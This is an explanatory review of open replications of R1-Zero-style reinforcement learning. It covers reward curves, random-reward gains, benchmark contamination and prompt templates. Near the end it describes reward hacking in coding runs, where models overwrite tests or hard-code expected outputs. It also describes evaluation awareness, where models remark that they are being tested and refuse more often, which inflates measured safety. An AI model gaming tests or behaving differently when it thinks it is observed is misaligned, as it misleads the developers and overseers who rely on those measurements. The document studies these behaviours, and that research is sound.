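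Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They report that the 3B base model learned to search for solutions and verify them, while the 0.5B model failed to learn to reason. They don't explain the difference, but the smaller model may have hit the target too rarely to learn much from the reward. They also trained the 3B Instruct model, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so readers can compare the two starting points on the same task. They presumably used proximal policy optimization (PPO), because the training options include a critic, the network that predicts reward in PPO.

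The release consists of the code, scripts that prepare the puzzles, and a public experiment log on Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. The documentation doesn't link to any trained weights, so seeing how the model's search changed from step to step requires repeating the run, which Pan and colleagues say costs under $30.

### Open R1: the distillation step, with logs

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) was the most ambitious of these projects, since it aimed to rebuild the whole pipeline. Hugging Face planned three steps:

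1. Reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models by running SFT on answers written by R1.
2. Reproduce the zero RL run that made R1-Zero, which would probably require new, large datasets.
3. Take a base model through several stages of SFT and RL to a finished reasoning model.

The first step produced three datasets. OpenR1-Math-220k, from February 2025, contains 220,000 R1 reasoning traces on mathematics problems. CodeForces-CoTs, from March, contains 100,000 R1 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. In May, Hugging Face released Mixture-of-Thoughts, with 350,000 verified traces on mathematics, coding and science, and marked the first step complete.

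Hugging Face also released a model trained on that last dataset. The model card, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, links to a training log and evaluation logs, and gives the learning rate, batch size and random seed. It also describes ten preliminary experiments, which developers often leave out, on settings such as the learning rate and the mix of data. Hugging Face tested the model after each of five passes over the data and published a plot of the results, but the card doesn't mention any checkpoints from those passes.

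| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The scores suggest that the distillation worked, though the model fell short on MATH-500. Because this was an SFT run, its log has no reward curve. As with Dolci, a researcher can search the 350,000 traces for a habit but can't find out why R1 wrote that way.

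For the RL step, Hugging Face published working tools: a GRPO training script, example configurations for small models, and a reward function that runs the model's code and returns the share of tests it passes. Under that reward, a program that handles only the easier cases but passes nine of ten tests still earns 0.9. The project's news list ends on 26 May 2025, and neither the second nor the third step is marked complete. Other groups reused the tools, including the developers of Tina, which is described below.

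### SimpleRL-Zoo: one recipe on ten base models

A group led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had been running similar experiments before R1 came out. Its blog post *7B Model and 8K Examples* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 25 January 2025) describes PPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8, and the group reported seeing the "aha moment" after just a few steps.

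Two months later, the same group's *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied zero RL to ten base models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. Most earlier replications had used only Qwen2.5, which the group suspected was unrepresentative because its pretraining included a lot of synthetic data, so they added Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models. Each run used GRPO on about 8,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy improved for all ten models, and answers became longer for nine.

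**Format rewards.** DeepSeek rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers. Zeng and colleagues tested a strict version that gave −1 to any answer that did not put its result in a box. This rule scores a correct answer without a box below a wrong answer in one, so it penalizes many correct attempts by a model that rarely uses boxes. Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B used boxes from the start, but its accuracy fell and its answers shortened later in the run.

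The researchers sorted the training problems into easy, medium and hard sets. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hard set its answers got longer but no more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B did worse as the problems got easier. GRPO would produce both results, because it provides no training signal when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right.

**SFT before RL.** Zeng and colleagues also applied SFT to Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset before the same RL. The best average score during RL was 49.6 with no SFT, 44.6 after 20 SFT steps and 34.4 after 1,000. In a separate experiment, SFT on short worked solutions to mathematics problems also limited how often the model later checked its work. These findings may not extend to Olmo 3's Think models, whose SFT data contains long reasoning.

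#### Counting verification

Answer length is easy to log, but a longer answer could contain more checking or more repetition. Zeng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, at successive points in training and mark four behaviours:

- backtracking, where the model notices an error and changes its approach
- verification, where it checks an intermediate result
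- subgoal setting, where it splits the problem into smaller steps
- enumeration, where it works through the possible cases

They then plotted the share of answers that contained each behaviour. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Score before and after RL | Change in behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 to 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
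| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 to 29.2 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 to 22.0 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 to 20.9 | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, and verification also grew |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 to 36.1 | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, and verification also grew |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 to 55.2 | Common from the start, with little change |
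| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 to 61.9 | Common from the start, with little change |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 5.3 to 18.6 | Rare throughout |

Qwen-2.5-7B gained 14.9 points and wrote longer answers, but it checked its work about as often as before. Higher scores and longer answers are therefore not enough to conclude that a model has learned to check its work.

GPT-4o's counts may be too high, because it was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours and because longer answers give it more places to find one. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the contrast between models, since Qwen-2.5-7B's answers also lengthened but its counts barely changed. Lenient counting is also unlikely to explain a rise as large as Mistral-Small-24B's, from almost none of its answers to half.

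### Open-Reasoner-Zero: a larger run, with its critics

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scaled up zero RL on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5B to 32B parameters. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, collected about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. They used PPO with no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly held the model near its starting point. The reward was 1 for a correct answer between the prescribed tags and 0 for anything else. The models learned the format quickly even without a separate reward for it.

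Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model scored slightly above a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base using RL without prior supervised fine-tuning: 48.1 against 47.0 on AIME 2024, 92.2 against 91.6 on MATH-500, and 55.5 against 55.0 on GPQA Diamond. Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each step used 8,192 rollouts, whereas DeepSeek reports 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's 32B run also used 512, Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled about 1.6 times as many answers in total.

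*Open Reasoner Zero* released its code, settings, data and final weights. Its Hugging Face page lists nine models: four trained models, their four matching critics, and one distilled model. None is labelled as an intermediate checkpoint.

Unusually, the release includes critics, which GRPO runs don't have. A critic predicts the eventual reward from each point in an answer, so a researcher can see where in a rollout it predicted success or failure. The conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the critic learned to give repetitive passages a low value, and that this helped keep training stable.

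### Tina: small updates and every checkpoint

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California trained at a small scale. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and trained it with GRPO on other projects' public datasets. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The starting model had already learned to reason from R1's answers, so Tina is not zero RL.

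LoRA makes checkpoints easier to publish because each one needs to contain only the added weights. *Tina Open-RS2 Reproduce (GRPO + LoRA)*, a third-party reproduction of one of the models, reports 36.9 million added weights, about 2.5% of the full model. Wang and colleagues released the code, training logs, evaluation scripts and all their checkpoints. *R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B LIMR*, one of the model cards, explains that users select a checkpoint by naming its subfolder.

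The reproduction has 12 checkpoints of its own, one every 50 steps from step 50 to step 600. Researchers can therefore test, without training anything, whether a behaviour appears at a similar point in two runs of nearly the same recipe. The same test on the other replications would require at least one new training run.

Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA works well here because RL mostly teaches the model the format of good reasoning rather than new knowledge. If so, the format should change early in training, which the checkpoints can be used to test. In their tests, with one answer per problem, the best model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.33%) and the starting model solved 7 (23.33%). Hugging Face sampled 64 answers per problem and got 30.7% for the same starting model, so part of the gain could be due to chance or different test settings. Wang and colleagues also chose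 the best checkpoint, from step 450, using the same benchmarks on which they report its performance, so its scores may overstate the improvement.

### Which projects release the trajectory

| Project | Training and reward | Final weights | Step checkpoints | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO; correct answer and format | Yes | No | Curves in the paper |
| TinyZero | Apparently PPO; correct equation | None linked | None linked | Public experiment log |
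| OpenR1-Distill-7B | SFT; no reward | Yes | None listed | Training and evaluation logs |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO; correct answer | All ten models | Promised | Curves in the paper |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO; correct answer | Four models and their critics | None listed | Curves in the paper |
| Tina | GRPO with LoRA; reward varies with the dataset | Yes | All saved checkpoints | Public training logs |

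Of the five replication projects, only Tina clearly provides a series of checkpoints saved during training. SimpleRL-Zoo's documentation, *simpleRL reason* (2025), promises "some of the intermediate checkpoints", and its example commands save one every five steps. But HKUST NLP Group's *Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo*, the repository for one of the project's ten models, contains a single set of weights.

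The lack of checkpoints and saved answers limits what others can do with Zeng and colleagues' behavioural data, the best among the replications. Zeng and colleagues released their analysis tools, including a viewer that shows a model's answers side by side at different training steps, but outsiders can't use it on the original runs without the checkpoints or the saved answers. Outsiders also can't repeat the verification counts with a stricter judge unless they retrain the models.

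The projects also trained models of at most 32B parameters, while *Ring-Zero* (2026) scales zero RL to a trillion parameters.

### What a curve can show without the rollouts

A reward curve shows whether the model is earning more reward and when the rate changes. It can also reveal a collapse, and outsiders who repeat the run can use it to check that theirs is on the same course. It can't show which answers earned the reward.

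Two batches can look identical on a curve of average reward even if the model learns from the reward in only one of them. Suppose a GRPO batch has two prompts with eight rollouts each. If the model solves one prompt every time and never solves the other, the average reward is 0.5 and all the advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from the reward. If it solves each prompt four times, the average is again 0.5, but the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

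Length curves are even harder to interpret. In Zeng and colleagues' first run, answers got shorter before they got longer. They found that the base model tended to write code alongside its explanation, and that RL quickly discouraged this. Someone who saw only the curve might have concluded that the model was at first learning to reason less.

Average length can also rise because some answers never end. Suppose a model's answers average 600 tokens, and then 5% of them begin to repeat themselves until they hit a limit of 8,192. The average rises to about 980 tokens, although the other 95% have not changed. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues distinguished this from growth in finished answers by tracking the share of answers that hit the limit and the average length of those that finished. Many of Mistral-7B's answers were cut off, and the researchers read them and found incoherent text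 in a mixture of languages.

The January blog post described Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers as growing regularly after the initial dip. In the later paper, the same measurements showed that the length of finished answers stayed roughly constant with both PPO and GRPO, and that most of the change in average length came from answers that hit the limit. Cut-offs are common because the model's context is only 4,000 tokens.

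A sudden jump in a training curve can also come from a changed setting. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to that change. A reader who has the curve but not the configuration file could easily mistake it for a new ability. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B run shows a similar jump around step 680, when reward and length both began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues had not explained it when they published.

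Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. After RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem, but 24.0 when Zeng and colleagues averaged over 32 answers per problem. A curve based on one answer per problem at each checkpoint could rise or fall several points by chance.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek claims that R1-Zero came to reconsider its work more often, that this change was sudden, and that RL produced it without anyone teaching the model to do so.

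The replications support the first claim for some models. Verification became much more common in Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, all outside the Qwen family. But Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B already showed plenty of verification and backtracking before RL, identified using GPT-4o. Open-Reasoner-Zero used base models of the same two sizes, so reflection in its trained models is weak evidence that RL created the behaviour. The evidence is less clear for TinyZero's 3B model, because Zeng and colleagues did not test that size and found some growth in verification in the two smaller Qwen models.

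The evidence that the change was sudden depends heavily on keywords. DeepSeek's example is a jump in how often the model used the word "wait". Hu and colleagues searched for five expressions, including "wait," and "however,", and found that throughout training, correct answers containing one of them were longer than the average answer. They interpret this as the model using more thinking time when it reflects. But a long answer has more chances to contain "however,", so the gap would appear even if the word had nothing to do with reflection.

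Zeng and colleagues compared keyword counts with GPT-4o's judgments of which behaviours appeared in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses. The keywords stayed rare throughout the run while the behaviours increased markedly, because the model often checked its work without using any of the expected words. Presumably, GRPO could also make "wait" more common just because the word happened to appear in correct answers, without the model checking its work any more than before.

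In DeepSeek's sample answer, the model writes partway through an equation that it has reached an "aha moment" and starts again. Its next steps largely repeat the algebra it had already done, and the printed extract stops before the final answer, so a reader can't tell whether restarting helped.

The claim that RL created the behaviour is the hardest to test. The best evidence for it is Mistral-Small-24B's rise from almost 0%, but RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts per step. If the base model backtracked in one answer out of a thousand, RL would have about eight examples at each step, yet the rate would round to 0%. In that case, RL could have amplified a rare behaviour that the model learned from its pretraining data, which is not public.

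The evidence therefore favours a narrower claim than DeepSeek's: RL can make checking common where it was rare, and the size of the increase depends on the base model. For R1-Zero, a researcher could count how often checking occurs in DeepSeek-V3-Base and in the final model, but would need the intermediate checkpoints or the training rollouts to find out whether it appeared suddenly.

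## Do the reward curves show learning? Random rewards, contaminated data and Olmo 3 RL-Zero

R1-Zero's base model is public, so researchers could check whether the behavior described as its "aha moment" was present before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition problems. The model already reconsidered its work in a fair number of answers, sometimes using the words "Aha" or "wait". R1-Zero did this more often, though not always with better results.

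If accuracy climbs for a few hundred steps, the model may be learning mathematics from the reward, or training may be bringing out an ability that the base model already had. One way to tell these apart is to replace the reward with a random one and see whether accuracy still climbs.

### Training on useless rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, using a different reward in each run. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before training.

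| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | MATH-500 after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known answer | 78.5 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Wrong | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by coin toss | 70.8 | +21.4 |
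| Format | Any with something written in a box | 63.2 | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalizes the answers that lose the toss, and those are just as likely to be right as the ones that win. The gain therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being right.

Gains from wrong labels are a little easier to explain than gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the model still got credit for mostly sound reasoning. An answer also earns a reward only if the verifier can extract a result from it, so this is partly a format reward.

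The effect was much weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is more recent than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

The effect also mostly did not appear in other model families. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 9.0 and 36.8 on MATH-500 before this training. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Someone who tested only Qwen could have concluded that almost any reward teaches mathematics.

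### What the random rewards amplified

Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. The share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards it rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose.

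The gap in accuracy doesn't prove that code helps, because the model might just be using code on easier problems. A better test is to force the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2. OLMo2-7B never wrote code unprompted, and its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

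The SFT version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the few without code. Rewarding the model for answer format or for wrong answers made it worse. When Shao and colleagues gave those rewards only to answers without Python, its score rose by 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward. The rewards still carried almost no information about mathematics, but they now discouraged the model from writing code.

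Code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added the same ban on Python to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training, format rewards stopped helping, but rewards for wrong answers still produced their full gain on MATH-500.

#### How a coin toss can push in one direction

A random advantage averages zero over many tosses, so it should have no consistent effect without GRPO's clipping term. A run usually makes several updates on each batch of answers, so $\rho$, the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one, moves away from 1. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, clipping cancels the effect of positive advantages on that token, while negative ones still lower its probability. Below $1-\varepsilon$, only positive advantages still have an effect, and they raise the token's probability.

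*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that started at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from either side. A token that started at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can pull it up but never down. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

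Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by disabling it in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although runs with some random seeds improved by chance. Their 2025 paper left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on clipping's contribution to an update and conclude that this contribution is too small to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them better. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. Some of the models they tested had already been trained on a stronger model's answers, so these gains don't necessarily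 contradict Shao and colleagues' results on ordinary Llama models.

### Memorized benchmarks

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data might contain the test problems, and that random rewards could be helping the model recall solutions it had seen. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama in 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

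This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To find out whether memory also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues needed problems that nobody could have memorized, so they generated long arithmetic expressions at random. The answers often have many decimal places, and a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. They therefore gave partial credit for a result $a$ near the true value $b$:

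$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 200 and the model answers 200.5, the first penalty is 0.25 and the second about 0.001, so the reward is about 0.75. An answer of 210 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error and 0.025 for relative error, which leaves 0.475.

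With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which shrank as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Inverting the correct reward made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment doesn't rule out mathematical strength. The random arithmetic problems are new to the model, but they also differ from MATH-500 because they consist of long calculations with little choice of method. A model whose random-reward gains came from switching to a better method would also fail to improve on them. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers.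 It may have memorized how to solve a type of problem as well as particular solutions.

### The prompt template

Developers usually wrap a question in a template, a fixed text with instructions and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A base model may not have been trained on that template. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models did best with no template, and suggested that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. The next table lists this result with other scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

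| What changed | Trained with RL? | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | No | 0.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's own template | No | 50.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | No | 61.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| No template | No | 69.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Random rewards | Yes | 70.8 | Shao and colleagues |
| Correct rewards | Yes | 78.5 | Shao and colleagues |

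Removing the template raises the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the group behind the random-reward experiments, reports that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points. The two groups' test settings differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, about 20 of the 29 points that correct rewards added seem to have been available without any training, so the remaining nine or so are better evidence of learning.

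Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about RL papers in general. They compared the starting scores in these papers with official or standardized results for the same models, and *Spurious Rewards* is the first paper on their list. They argue that a method claiming to improve reasoning should at least beat the model's score before training when it is given a few worked examples. Random rewards beat that score by nine points here.

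Liu and colleagues also found an artefact in length curves. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its length, which discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage and one is ten times as long, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, answers stopped growing out of control and wrong answers became much shorter. The PPO code of Open-Reasoner-Zero and of the first SimpleRL experiments also divides by length, which may explain some of the growth that those projects reported.

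### Where the explanations conflict

Contamination, clipping and the template could all be contributing to the same gain on MATH-500. Clipping strengthens what the model already tends to do. If Qwen's template steers the model away from its usual way of answering, which includes writing Python and recalling solutions, even random rewards could gradually restore that behavior, and the score would return to roughly its level without a template. Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain how random rewards bring back memorized answers.

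The accounts disagree about whether random rewards should help on fresh problems. They never should if memorization is essential, but they sometimes should if any good but underused method is enough. If Chen and colleagues are right about the size of the clipping effect, something other than clipping must explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

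*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random-reward training to measure what different OLMo 2 checkpoints already contain. A later checkpoint changed more than an earlier one, even when both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the study replaced the questions with random tokens, the effects of training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The instruction alone can therefore bring out behaviour that random updates then reinforce. Anyone can look up what Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on between the two checkpoints to investigate why they differ, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen.

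### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Ettinger and colleagues cite all three problems (random rewards, contamination and templates) as reasons for building Olmo 3 RL-Zero. They applied RL directly to the 7B base model in four domains: mathematics, code, instruction following that a program can check, and general chat. A fifth run mixed all four.

For mathematics, the Olmo 3 team started from four public collections, removed duplicates and non-English problems, then grouped similar problems in the three largest collections and kept one from each group. They also removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data, the midtraining data or the benchmarks, and prompts that the base model solved in all eight tries. This left 13,300 problems. The prompts for the other domains came from Dolci Think RL.

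The Olmo 3 team also looked for a good prompt template before training. Simple instructions worked far better than the usual markers around the reasoning, because the base model had rarely seen those markers. The team chose a prompt for each domain by how often the base model found at least one right answer in several tries, and removed special formatting from the test questions. When RL starts from a well-chosen prompt, the model can gain less reward just by getting used to the template.

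In the mathematics run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly for the first couple of hundred steps, then more slowly. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries also rose. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that RL extended what the model could do, although the base model might have solved the same problems if given a few hundred tries. Every domain improved in the mixed run, but less than in its own separate run.

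Ettinger and colleagues repeated Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment on the Olmo 3 base model, and scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark. They read this as evidence that the decontamination worked, but OLMo 2 and most Llama models didn't benefit from random rewards either, and nobody had cleaned their data for that purpose. The flat result could equally mean that the base model had no underused method like Qwen's code reasoning, or that the carefully chosen prompt had already led the model to use such a method. Either way, training on random rewards doesn't raise scores in this setup, so the rise under correct rewards must depend on the information in the rewards.

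That still doesn't show that RL created the skills, because Ai2 put reasoning traces into the midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL on two early versions of the base model with different midtraining data. The version with too little reasoning data never began to write longer answers or learned to backtrack or check its results. The pretraining and midtraining data therefore helped determine which habits RL could strengthen.

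#### What is public, and what the 3.1 runs changed

Ai2 released a final model and a prompt set for each of the five runs, and the Olmo 3 paper links to training logs. In December 2025, Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 versions of the mathematics and code models. Ai2 says these came from longer and more stable training and are stronger baselines for RL research. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much the extra training or the added stability contributed.

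Ai2's model card, *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, doesn't name any step checkpoints and still lists the logs as "coming soon". Its table pairs the model with the mathematics prompts, but the training description mistakenly says Ai2 trained it on the code prompts, probably because someone copied the text from the code model's card.

According to the upload notes, Ai2 took the final model in *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* from step 800 and the one in *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code*, the original code model, from step 3,000. The two were trained on different domains, so we can't tell from these step counts how much longer the 3.1 runs were. Outsiders have the logs of training between the base and final models, but would probably have to repeat the run to get the intermediate weights.

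### Reward hacking and the limits of a closed base model

Coding is well suited to studying reward hacking because a model can pass tests without solving the problem. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will begin, recorded GRPO runs step by step in two coding environments. In the first, which has 992 programming problems, the model could overwrite the tests meant to check its work. The researchers tried 31 combinations of settings such as learning rate, KL penalty and problem order. In the second, the prompt showed example tests, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. The researchers did 20 runs there, with ten random seeds per model, so the runs can show how much the start of hacking varies by chance. They plan to release the records.

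The starting model clearly matters for hacking. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. It's hard to explain such a difference when the base models' training data isn't public. Olmo 3's data is public, so a researcher studying RL-Zero's code run could search the pretraining and midtraining data for code that tampers with its own tests.

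Suppose a Qwen model starts hard-coding test outputs at step 200, and by step 400 it does so in 40% of its answers. The model may have learned to cheat from the reward, or the reward may have brought out a habit from pretraining. If the model learned it from the reward, fixing the verifier should be enough, but a habit from pretraining could return under another reward or a different prompt.

A random-reward run and a few alternative prompts would show how easily the behaviour appears without a reward for it. Sampling the base model also helps, but it can't rule out a rare behaviour. If 3,000 answers contain no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, which is often enough for a large RL run to reinforce it. The trajectory of a model with unknown pretraining data can therefore show when a behaviour became common, but not whether RL created it or made an existing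 behaviour more frequent. For Olmo 3, researchers can remove the suspect documents, repeat the midtraining and run the same RL again.

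## When a model starts to say it is being tested: evaluation awareness across Olmo 3's checkpoints

Researchers have used Olmo 3's checkpoints and data to trace a behaviour that bears directly on safety testing. Reasoning models sometimes write, while working through a request, that the user may be testing them. This is called verbalized evaluation awareness, where evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

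Developers test models to predict how the models will behave in ordinary use. If a model refuses a dangerous request only because it identifies the request as a test, its refusal rate overstates its safety. Unstated awareness is hard to measure, but anyone with the model's reasoning text can count remarks about being tested and compare the counts across checkpoints.

### The difference between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

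Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a joint project of the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, prompted this investigation. They ran open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks and had another language model, GPT-5 mini, read the reasoning in each rollout. GPT-5 mini either quoted a passage in which the model explicitly considered that it might be under evaluation or reported that there was none.

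About 3% to 6% of rollouts contained such a passage, and those rollouts refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others. Even if the passages caused the whole gap, they would raise a benchmark's overall refusal rate by at most 1.1 points (an 18-point gap in 6% of rollouts). But newer models produced these passages more often, and if half of all rollouts contained one, the same gap would add 9 points.

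The rate at which the model said it was being tested nearly doubled from Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extra three weeks of RLVR that produced Olmo 3.1 seemed the obvious cause.

### Following the remark through training

Two researchers followed up in June 2026, applying the same judge prompt to answers from many more Olmo 3 checkpoints. They sampled eight answers to each of 444 prompts, or 3,552 answers per checkpoint. They took 100 prompts each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, which collect harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The other 44 came from AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for a model with tools to carry out.

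They tested five checkpoints from pretraining, a series from SFT, the one DPO checkpoint that Ai2 released, and ten from between steps 50 and 2,300 of the RLVR run that ended in Olmo 3.1. So Ai2's repositories hold intermediate checkpoints for SFT and RLVR, although its papers and model cards mostly name only the final ones.

**Base model.** During pretraining, the model learned to put its reasoning in the expected format. It did so in none of its rollouts at step 0 and in 68% at step 656,000. Only about 1.2% of the reasoning at that last checkpoint mentioned a test, and the researchers concluded that this behaviour was negligible in pretraining.

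Base-model training then continues with mid-training and a long-context phase. A reader of the study noticed that the finished base model, plotted as step 0 of SFT, already had an average rate of about 15%. A reader then ran the checkpoints in between and reported that most of the jump came with the long-context data. This was an informal extension, but if it holds up, the model was already saying fairly often that it was being tested before post-training began.

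Another reader suspected that a change of judge model alone could have produced the jump, because a note in the project's repository described different judges for the pretraining, base and post-training checkpoints. One of the researchers replied that the note was out of date and that GPT-5 mini had judged every stage in the published results.

The rate at which the model said it was being tested was already high by step 1,000 of SFT, up from the base model, and it fell slightly over the rest of the stage. For a closer look at the start of SFT, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* has checkpoints from a re-run of the first 100 steps.

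**DPO.** At the single DPO checkpoint the rate was sharply lower.

During RLVR, the rate rose again on all five benchmarks. From step 50 to step 2,300, it rose about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress. Fortress, which has the longest and most realistic prompts of the five, had the lowest rate throughout, while bare harmful requests had a much higher one.

The increase was uneven, but results on the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together. Sampling noise would have affected each benchmark independently, so the fluctuations probably reflect real differences between checkpoints. Comparing just two checkpoints is therefore risky, since either one might be temporarily high or low.

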